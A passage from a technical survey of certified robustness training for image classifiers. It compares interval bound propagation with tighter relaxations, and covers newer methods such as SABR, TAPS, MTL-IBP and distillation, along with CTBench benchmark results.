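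That theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. The network may be far larger than an ordinary one with the same accuracy, and gradient descent may not find it. Baader and colleagues suggested that training with a tighter relaxation would make more functions available to a network of a given size. Mao and colleagues proposed training on multi-neuron relaxations for the same reason, but left designing a practical algorithm to future work.

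## Why looser bounds often train better networks

At large perturbation radii, networks trained on tight bounds usually have higher certified errors than networks trained on looser interval bounds. This is surprising because tighter relaxations certify more images on ordinary networks and can bound more functions exactly.

### The puzzle in exact terms

Suppose one relaxation gives bounds at least as tight as another's on every network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) proves that the lowest certified error attainable with the tighter relaxation is no higher than with the looser one. At the looser relaxation's best weights, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does, and its own best weights can't do worse. Looser bounds would therefore have no advantage with a perfect optimiser, so the puzzle is why gradient descent often finds better weights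 with them.

For most pairs of relaxations, which one is tighter depends on the network. CROWN is usually tighter than intervals on ordinary networks, but not on networks trained with intervals. On one fully connected MNIST network that Jovanović and colleagues trained with intervals at ε = 0.3, intervals gave a certified error of 26.0% and CROWN gave 96.3%. However, one version of DiffAI's hybrid zonotopes, which treats unstable neurons as intervals do but keeps always-on neurons exact, is never looser than intervals.

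### Five relaxations compared

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks on five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation that had trained it. The radius was 0.3 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. To score tightness, they tried every relaxation on one ordinary MNIST network at 100 radii up to 0.07 and took the area under the curve of certified images. The "CROWN-IBP bound" in the table uses intervals for the hidden neurons and one CROWN backward pass for the margins. The other columns give certified errors, for fully connected (FC) or convolutional networks:

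| Relaxation | Tightness score | MNIST, FC | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, FC | Fashion, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 26.0% | 13.2% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 71.1% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 1.76 | 43.0% | 16.3% | 60.4% | 52.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | 29.5% | 24.6% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 35.8% | 30.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
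| CROWN | 3.36 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 76.6% | out of memory |

Intervals did best in five of the six columns and lost the other by 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between random seeds. Their 17-point lead over hybrid zonotopes on the first network is the clearest case of the paradox, because hybrid zonotopes are certainly the tighter of the two.

The effect depends on the radius. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ had a certified error of 7.5% on the fully connected MNIST network, compared with 10.5% for intervals. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledged that the effect rarely appears at such small radii.

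### Bounds that jump

One of their explanations is that some relaxations make the training loss discontinuous. The two-neuron network shows how, if we add a bias c to both neurons and let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1. The neurons' inputs then lie between c − 2 and c + 2, so CROWN's lower line switches from z ≥ 0 to z ≥ ẑ as c passes zero. The lower bounds on z₁ + z₂ are:

| Bias c | Intervals | DeepZ | CROWN | True minimum |
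|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | −1.045 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0 | −1.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.995 | −1.98 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.945 | −1.8 | 0 |

If the margin is z₁ + z₂ + 1, the robust loss with CROWN jumps from 0.31 to 1.30 as c increases past zero, although the network hardly changes. Just below zero the bound is flat, so the gradient doesn't reflect the drop in the bound at zero. Just above zero the bound rises with c, so gradient descent increases c and moves further from the better values below zero.

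Hybrid zonotope bounds jump when a neuron becomes always on. As c approaches 2, the upper bound on z₁ + z₂ approaches 8, but at c = 2 both neurons are always on and the bound drops to the exact value, 6. Jovanović and colleagues proved that interval and DeepZ bounds never jump. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero, so its lines approach those for stable neurons.

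One experiment tested whether jumps do harm by making intervals artificially loose in two ways. The first widened both ends of every interval by a constant ω before each ReLU. The second widened them by an amount that varied between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bound tighter but gives it jumps. On the convolutional MNIST network with ω = 2, constant widening gave a certified error of 26.6%. A sawtooth with one jump per unit gave 21.7%, but the error rose to 75.1% with 300 jumps per unit and to 88.7% with 1,000, which is no better than always giving the same answer. With many jumps, the tighter bound trained worse networks, and the number of jumps was the main difference. At ω = 0.01, however, all the versions did about equally well, so small jumps may not matter.

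### Bounds that react sharply to the weights

DeepZ has no jumps but still trains poorly. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient, write the network's bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ, and define sensitivity as the highest degree these polynomials can reach. A function of high degree can have many peaks and dips where gradient descent may get stuck.

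In the two-neuron network, DeepZ's lower bound on z₁ + z₂ is (c + 2)(c − 1)/2, which is lowest at c = −0.5. Training to raise this bound from c = −0.6 lowers c until both neurons are always off and the bound is stuck at 0. Starting from c = −0.4, training raises c, and the bound eventually becomes positive. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in c.

The degree multiplies from layer to layer because DeepZ's slopes are ratios of earlier bounds. In a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the degree can reach 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN and 20,100 for the CROWN-IBP bound. For intervals and hybrid zonotopes, it is always 1.

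These figures are upper limits, and a polynomial of high degree can still be almost linear if its higher coefficients are small enough. The two properties also explain the results only loosely. The CROWN-IBP bound has both jumps and high sensitivity, yet it trained better networks than DeepZ in all six comparisons. Its lower degree may be the reason, but if so, counting good and bad properties doesn't predict which relaxation will do better.

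Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but none of their modifications trained better networks than intervals. For example, if CROWN always uses z ≥ ẑ for unstable neurons, it no longer switches lines at c = 0, but its bound now jumps when a neuron becomes always off. Using the same line for always-off neurons removes that jump but makes the bound extremely loose.

### Smoothness of the loss

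Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction during training, and how much the gradient changed in size and direction from one step to the next. On CIFAR-10, with the radius rising to 8/255, the loss varied little for intervals throughout training and much more for the CROWN-IBP bound and Wong and Kolter's bound. Early in the rise, the training loss was 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's bound and 1.64 for intervals. By the end, intervals had the lower loss, and the best certified errors were 73.9% for Wong and Kolter's bound and 73.2% for intervals.

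Their theory starts from the form that a linear relaxation gives to an upper bound on a score:

g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + r

The vector g acts as an approximate gradient with respect to the pixels, and r is the rest of the bound. (A lower bound has a minus sign before ε.) For CROWN's lower bound on z₁ + z₂ in the example, g jumps from (0, 0) to (2, 0) as c passes zero. For DeepZ, g is ((c + 2)/2, 0), which changes gradually, and for intervals it is always zero. Lee and colleagues proved a limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change between two sets of weights. The limit grows with larger changes in g, and the terms that depend on those changes are zero for intervals.

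The theorem assumes that r changes smoothly with the weights. For interval relaxations, r contains the whole bound, so this assumption contains much of the conclusion. Jovanović and colleagues also objected that the smoothness assumptions fail for discontinuous relaxations, including CROWN and hybrid zonotopes. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

Smoothness alone isn't enough. When Lee and colleagues changed the CROWN-IBP bound to use z ≥ 0 for every unstable neuron, the loss became smoother, but the looser bound trained worse networks. They then chose the lower slopes with one gradient step per training example, which set many of them to zero while tightening the bound. The table gives certified errors on CIFAR-10 for the same small network, each computed with the bound used in training:

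| Radius ε | Intervals | CROWN-IBP bound | Wong and Kolter's bound | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% | 61.52% |
| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% | 66.90% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

Wong and Kolter's bound performs best at the smallest radius but worse than interval bounds from 6/255 upwards. The optimised slopes do well at every radius. But they make the bound both tighter and smoother than the CROWN-IBP bound, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tightness from that of smoothness.

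Lee and colleagues suggest that the gradual increase in radius contributes to the reversal. With a tight bound, training quickly finds weights that suit a small radius. If the loss surface is rough, later steps can't move far enough to reach the different weights that suit a large radius.

### How interval training changes the network

Interval training also makes the network easier to bound. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures this with propagation tightness, τ. It is the width of the smallest interval that contains an output's true range, divided by the width of the interval that IBP computes. A value of 1 means IBP is exact.

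In the earlier example where x₂ has weights w and −w, suppose both neurons are always on. The true range of z₁ + z₂ then has half-width 2ε, while IBP gives 2ε(1 + |w|). Therefore

τ = 1/(1 + |w|)

which is 0.5 for w = 1 and rises to 1 as w falls to zero. For ReLU networks, the paper computes τ for an infinitely small radius, so that no neuron switches. On a small MNIST network this estimate was within 2.2% of the exact ratio up to ε = 0.1.

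High tightness severely restricts a network. For IBP to be exact on a linear network with one hidden layer, all paths from a given input to a given output must contribute with the same sign. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, this means only 19 of the 100 signs in the overall weight matrix can be chosen freely. With random weights and 500 hidden units, the expected width of the exact bounds is only 0.056 times that of the IBP bounds, and this ratio falls exponentially as layers are added.

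The paper proves that the robust part of the interval loss pushes τ upwards in linear networks, under conditions on the gradients. Its experiments show the same effect in ReLU networks. The table compares three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 using the same four-layer architecture. COLT attacks a linear relaxation of the network and uses no intervals. The error rates for COLT come from earlier work.

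| Training | Radius ε | Tightness τ | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 2/255 | 0.001 | 18.8% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 21.6% | 39.3% |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 37.0% | 48.7% |
| PGD attacks | 8/255 | 0.007 | 30.7% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 48.3% | 73.3% |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 57.8% | 69.0% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the restriction that interval training places on a network reduces its accuracy so much that COLT has both lower clean error and lower certified error. At 8/255, interval-trained networks still have higher clean error than COLT, but more of their correct answers are certified.

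This suggests that a loose bound can help because it pushes harder towards networks that are easy to certify. The explanations based on optimisation are still needed, though. Hybrid zonotopes would certify at least as many images on the networks that interval training finds, so something must keep gradient descent from reaching those networks when training uses hybrid zonotopes.

### Moving from a tight bound to intervals

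CROWN-IBP, the training method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a tight bound early and a loose one later. It computes two lower bounds on each margin and trains on their weighted average:

(1 − β) · interval bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

In the original two-neuron network, with no added bias, the interval bound on the margin is b − 4 and the CROWN-IBP bound is b − 3. Weighting them equally (β = 0.5) gives b − 3.5, which is valid because an average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals, so its computation grows linearly with depth, while full CROWN's grows quadratically. As the radius rises, β falls from 1 to 0, so training ends on intervals alone.

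Lee and colleagues compared certified errors on CIFAR-10 with and without this transition. The 66.94% is the figure that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published.

| Radius ε | Intervals throughout | CROWN-IBP bound throughout | Transition to intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.48% | 46.22% | 52.26% |
| 8/255 | 70.86% | 73.34% | 66.94% |

Switching from the tight bound to interval training helps at the large radius but hurts at the small one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the tight bound gives interval training a good starting point. Lee and colleagues instead credit the smoother interval loss, which keeps the network from settling on weights that suit only a small radius. These explanations are compatible because they concern the start and end of training, respectively.

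Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, improved the start of interval training. They chose the initial weights so that intervals stay roughly the same width from layer to layer. In Wong and Kolter's random network, where the intervals grew about fourfold per layer, this would mean making the weights about a quarter as large. They also added batch normalisation and a regularisation term. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit these changes with improving results and shortening the period in which the radius rises. Later studies that follow this schedule use 160 passes through CIFAR-10, compared with 3,200 for Gowal and colleagues.

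Smaller initial weights do not change τ, because they shrink the true range and the computed interval by the same factor. They keep the loss manageable at the start, but training still has to make the intervals tight relative to the true range.

### Smoothing the loss

If tight relaxations train networks poorly because the loss surface is rough, smoothing that surface should let them train well. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss at each set of weights with its average over nearby weights, drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that the smoothed loss has no jumps and that its local minima are less sharp.

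In the two-neuron network with bias c, averaging CROWN's lower bound on z₁ + z₂ over random changes to c with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives −0.30 at c = −0.1, −0.92 at c = 0 and −1.47 at c = 0.1. This turns the jump into a slope, so the gradient now points towards the better values at negative c. Too much smoothing would flatten the whole curve and make the best weights harder to find.

Balauca and colleagues estimated the smoothed gradient in two ways. One, PGPE, shifts the weights by random amounts in opposite directions and compares the resulting losses, so it needs no gradients of the bound. They used PGPE with 256 samples per step to train a convolutional network with only a few thousand weights, and computed certified errors with a strong complete verifier. DeepPoly here is the same relaxation as CROWN.

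| Dataset | Radius ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 8.77% | 9.96% | 12.98% | 8.47% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 22.77% | 33.31% | 26.00% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.31% | 63.28% | 65.91% | 61.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.28% | 77.03% | 78.25% | 77.81% |

With PGPE, the tight bound beats interval bounds in every row, as expected from the smoothing argument. But ordinary interval training is still best at both large radii. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, which may explain part of their success. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network had a certified error of 5.98%, and 304 GPU-hours of training lowered it only to 5.81%.

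The less computationally demanding method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights. It doubles the computation per training step and works on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with 281,000 weights had a certified error of 54.64% with intervals, 46.84% with plain DeepPoly and 45.09% with DeepPoly and RGS. Most of the gain over intervals therefore came from the tight bound. At 8/255, intervals had the lower error, at 70.88% compared with 74.75% for DeepPoly with RGS.

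RGS has a theoretical gap where the loss jumps. At c = 0 in the example, CROWN's bound has slope 0 on one side and slope 2 on the other, so the averaged gradient is 1. But the smoothed bound falls there, at a rate of about 7 per unit of c. The averaged gradient can thus point in the wrong direction because it leaves out the drop at the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the smoothed gradient for discontinuous losses. The success of RGS is therefore weak evidence that jumps were the main obstacle.

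Starting from interval-trained weights helped more at large radii. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, further training with DeepPoly and RGS lowered the certified error from 12.29% to 11.31%. Without that start, the same method reached 12.96%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified error fell only from 70.88% to 70.75%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii leave so many neurons unstable that networks need stronger regularisation than DeepPoly provides.

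### Tuning and compute

Another possible explanation is that researchers have spent more effort on intervals. Some of the comparisons by Jovanović and colleagues favour intervals. On CIFAR-10, they trained with intervals for 3,200 passes over the training data, but with DeepZ and hybrid zonotopes for 240. On SVHN the figures were 2,200 and 100, although they reported that longer training did not help the tighter relaxations. For Fashion-MNIST they reused the settings tuned on MNIST.

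The MNIST comparison is fairer because each relaxation was trained for 200 passes and tuned separately, but the reported interval results were the best of ten random seeds. On the fully connected network, intervals averaged 29.3% over the seeds, about the same as the 29.5% from a single run with the CROWN-IBP bound. Doubling the learning rate on this network gave 38.9% for intervals and 29.7% for the CROWN-IBP bound, so part of the paradox depends on the settings.

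The convolutional MNIST network gives much stronger evidence. Jovanović and colleagues changed the initial weights, learning rate, optimiser, regularisation and amount of training data, one at a time. In all eleven variations, training with intervals beat training with CROWN, DeepZ or the CROWN-IBP bound by at least eight percentage points. The interval results had a standard deviation of about half a point across seeds. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap.

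Compute matters more when the aim is the best possible network. By Balauca and colleagues' figures, training the 281,000-weight CIFAR-10 network on DeepPoly with RGS would take about 350 hours of graphics-card time, while interval training took one hour. The time saved can be used to train a bigger network with intervals. At a radius of 2/255, a network with 17.2 million weights reached a certified error of 44.01% with intervals, slightly better than the small network's 45.09%. DeepPoly needed too much compute to run on the bigger network. However, a network with 1.25 million weights reached 40.66% with DeepPoly and RGS, so at this radius the tight bound can make up for a much smaller network.

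Kaulen and colleagues found that poor tuning is common even among interval-based methods. They searched automatically over learning rates, schedules, training radii and loss weights for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The settings they found often beat published ones and made recent advances look smaller, especially at large radii. Most of the comparisons above use one configuration per method, so they are uncertain when the gap is only a point or two. The search covered methods that use intervals, so it is unclear how much similar tuning would improve training on a purely linear relaxation.

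## How far certified training has come by 2026

Most of the leading methods since 2022 train on an estimate of the worst-case loss rather than a strict upper bound. The estimate is usually lower than the interval bound and may fall below the true worst-case loss. This can't make a certificate wrong, because a complete verifier certifies the finished network without using the estimate.

To write these losses down, let Bⱼ(x, r) be the interval bound on the margin over class j when every pixel stays within r of x. The loss of pure interval training is

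L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−Bⱼ(x, ε))), summed over all j ≠ t

Let L_adv be the ordinary loss at the point that an attack such as PGD finds. For the two-neuron network with b = 3.5 and inputs between −1 and 1, the attack finds the worst point, so L_adv equals the true worst-case loss of 0.20. L_IBP is 0.97.

### SABR: a small box around an adversarial point

SABR, a method that Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced, computes interval bounds for only part of the allowed region. It first runs PGD from the training image x. It then chooses a smaller radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the point that PGD found just far enough towards x for a box of this radius to fit inside the allowed region. If x′ is the centre of that box, the loss is

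L_SABR = log(1 + Σ exp(−Bⱼ(x′, λε)))

With λ = 1 this is interval training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

In the two-neuron network, suppose PGD finds x = (1, 0) and λ = 0.4. The centre of the small box moves to (0.6, 0), so x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 1 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0.4. Each neuron outputs at most 1.4, which gives a margin of at least b − 2.8. The true worst margin is b − 2, and intervals over the full region give b − 4. SABR's estimate is no higher than the true worst margin here because the small box contains a worst point. If the box contains no worst point, the estimate can be too high.

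### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, split the network instead of shrinking the region. Their method, TAPS, runs intervals through the early layers, which gives a box of possible values z for some hidden layer. It then attacks the remaining layers, g, from inside that box:

L_TAPS = log(1 + Σ exp(max over z in the box of { gⱼ(z) − gₜ(z) }))

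A separate PGD attack estimates the maximum for each rival class. The oversized box raises this estimate, and PGD can lower it by missing the maximum, so the two errors partly cancel.

TAPS gains nothing on the two-neuron network, because the box allows both neurons to output 2 and the attack finds this point even though the network cannot reach it. TAPS does help if a later layer computes max(z₁ − z₂, 0) + max(z₂ − z₁, 0), the absolute difference between the outputs. Intervals bound each term by 2 and the sum by 4, while an attack inside the box finds at most 2, which is the true maximum.

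Training the early layers requires a gradient through the attack, and PGD does not supply a well-defined one. Mao, Müller and colleagues therefore chose a rule for how the attack point moves with the box. If a hidden value has limits l and u, moving l shifts the attack point z by a fraction

max(0, 1 − 2(z − l)/(u − l))

of that movement, and the rule for u mirrors this. COLT has no such link. It trains the network in stages, which takes almost two days for four layers.

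TAPS multiplies its loss by the IBP loss, L_IBP, to keep the network easy to verify. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full region.

### MTL-IBP: mixing the two losses

The simplest method, MTL-IBP, averages the adversarial and interval losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP

It comes from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023), which also tried averaging the margins before computing the loss (CC-IBP) and averaging the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). For the two-neuron network with α = 0.5, it gives a loss of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for CC-IBP and 0.44 for Exp-IBP.

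"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" calls a loss "expressive" if one coefficient can move it continuously from the adversarial loss L_adv to the IBP loss L_IBP. SABR is expressive, with λ as the coefficient. After careful tuning, SABR and the paper's three mixtures gave similar results on the larger datasets, so the exact formula seems to matter less than being able to adjust the balance between the two losses.

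SABR and TAPS were meant to work by estimating the worst-case loss more accurately, but the evidence for this explanation is weak. De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound to approximate the worst-case loss on 100 CIFAR-10 validation images. The coefficients that best balanced clean and worst-case loss did not always give the closest estimates. They gave estimates that were too high at a radius of 2/255 and too low at 8/255.

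### Leaving more work to the verifier

The best coefficient at small radii puts very little weight on intervals. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best setting that Mao, Balauca and Vechev later found for MTL-IBP was α = 0.01, compared with 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, λ was 0.1 and 0.7. Intervals alone then certify almost nothing, as these certified accuracies (100% minus the certified error) at 2/255 show:

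| Training | Certified by intervals | Certified by the CROWN-IBP bound | Certified by a complete verifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The interval loss is still essential, even when its weight is only 1%. The same verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, at 1,000 seconds per image, on a network trained only on PGD attacks.

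Giving up the strict bound during training helps only while the network remains easy enough to verify. Mao and colleagues tested TAPS on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with different weights on the interval loss. With the interval loss alone, verification took 2.3 seconds per image and certified 93.15% of images. With the usual TAPS mixture, it took 6.9 seconds per image and certified 93.62%. Without the interval loss, verification took 817 seconds per image and certified only 17.5% of the images it reached within a two-day limit.

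### CTBench: the same conditions for every method

Papers on certified training usually copy scores for competing methods from earlier papers, even though the verifiers, training schedules and tuning effort differ. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) implemented the methods in one code library and retuned them all.

All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional design with more than ten million weights, and the verifier has up to 1,000 seconds per image. Mao, Balauca and Vechev also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and adjusted the penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting.

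The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The 2018 rows are for the best single networks of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, and for the interval-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
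| Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018 | 98.92 / 96.33 | 85.13 / 56.90 | 68.28 / 53.89 | 28.67 / 21.78 | none |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 98.94 / 97.77 | 98.34 / 91.95 | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 | none |
| Intervals, retuned | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
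| SABR, retuned | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS, retuned | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS, retuned | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The largest advance since 2018 is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the best clean and certified accuracies in the table have risen by about nine and eleven points. Better verifiers account for little of the improvement over Gowal and colleagues, because their network misclassified 45.09% of the images under PGD attack. Even a perfect verifier could not have certified more than the remaining 54.91%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy has risen by only 3.4 points.

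### How much of the progress survived

Retuning improved plain interval training as well as the newer methods. The next table gives the lead in certified accuracy of the best of SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP over interval training, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Radius ε | Lead as published | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
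| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

Most of the lead over interval training remained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At the larger radii, less than a third remained, which is about the size of the variation between random seeds. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training averaged 93.82% over three seeds and TAPS averaged 93.90%, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

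The newer methods have clearly higher clean accuracy at 8/255. MTL-IBP classifies 54.28% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 48.51% for interval training, a slightly larger difference than in the published results.

In CTBench, Mao and colleagues tuned mainly for certified accuracy, which sometimes lowered clean accuracy. At 2/255, the clean accuracy of STAPS fell from the published 79.76% to 77.05%. In the wider search by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR was generally better when clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP was generally better when certified accuracy matters most. The settings found in that search produced new state-of-the-art results, so the CTBench scores are not the best available.

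Some published scores are probably also slightly optimistic. De Palma and colleagues acknowledged tuning directly on the images used for evaluation, and said this appeared to be standard practice in the field.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two methods published in 2026 use a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is more accurate but hard to verify, and the student is a certifiable network of the same design.

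*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss to make the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. For each feature, CC-Dist mixes the student's value on the attacked image with the student's interval limits, using the same coefficient α as CC-IBP, to get a range. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value on the clean image to the further end of that range. The table gives average clean and certified accuracy over six runs, in per cent. ImageNet64 is the shrunken version of ImageNet that Gowal and colleagues used.

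| Dataset | Radius ε | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

Certified accuracy rises by about one percentage point or less, and the gain at 8/255 is within the experimental uncertainty. Clean accuracy rises by one to two and a half points. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for a student and 1.2% for its teacher, so the student remained verifiable despite learning from a network that was barely verifiable.

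Later in 2026, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a simpler loss called AD-CERT:

(1 − α) · KL(P(x) ‖ Q(x + δ)) + α · L_IBP

P(x) contains the teacher's class probabilities for the clean image, and Q(x + δ) contains the student's for the attacked image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. The loss is the same as in MTL-IBP, except that the adversarial part uses the teacher's probabilities instead of the true label. Because the teacher never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, increasing the student's margins without limit does not keep reducing the adversarial part.

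AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. These figures are 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points above the best earlier results for ReLU networks in the paper's comparison. On MNIST the improvement was one to three images in 10,000.

Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by 5.4 points at 2/255 when both methods use the same teacher and settings. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist reached only 59.80% with them, compared with the 64.43% that De Palma reported. Most of the 5.4 points therefore probably comes from the settings or the teacher. CC-Dist also had higher clean accuracy in the same comparison, 81.04% against 79.21%.

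### Accuracy lost to certification

With ordinary training, the CTBench network reaches a clean accuracy of 99.50% on MNIST, 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and about 12 points on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it lowers it by 12 points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and by 37 points at 8/255.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 29 points, from 64.41% at radius 2/255 to 35.41% at 8/255. Much of this drop may occur because the task is harder at the larger radius. Accuracy under attack, which requires no certificates, fell by 30 points for the best adversarially trained network in CTBench, from 72.42% to 42.48%. But at 8/255 that network still classified 78.95% of unperturbed images correctly, so aiming for robustness does not by itself explain why certified networks misclassify almost half of them.

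A better verifier would hardly raise certified accuracy at radius 8/255. The MTL-IBP network withstands attacks on 36.02% of the images, only 0.6 points above its certified accuracy. Two complete verifiers that Mao and colleagues compared disagreed on just nine of 10,000 images. Different training methods also tend to fail on the same images. At this radius, there were 5,206 images on which the verifier certified none of six networks trained in different ways. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been only 766 such images.

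### Larger images and networks

The largest images in these results are still 64 × 64 pixels. On ImageNet64, at a perturbation radius of 1/255, certified accuracy rose from 6.13% in 2018 to 14.12% with CC-Dist, whose network classifies 28.62% of the unperturbed images correctly. For comparison, De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network that withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.70% of ImageNet photographs that had not been reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

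More capacity helps somewhat. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, replacing a five-layer network with the seven-layer one reduced the number of uncertified images from 771 to 620 for interval training, and from 746 to 610 for MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the published certified accuracy of interval training was 52.85% with the seven-layer network and 56.18% with one twice as wide. But retuning alone gave 55.99% at the original width, so much of the apparent benefit of size may come from better settings.

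De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that certified training does better relative to adversarial training when networks are shallower. In some CIFAR-10 tests with large perturbation radii, interval-trained networks withstood attacks better than networks trained with ten-step PGD.

### Training and verification time

In CTBench, verification usually took longer than training on CIFAR-10. The table gives hours on one graphics card, with a different model of card for each radius:

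| Method | Training, 2/255 | Verification, 2/255 | Training, 8/255 | Verification, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | 36 | 3 | 5 |
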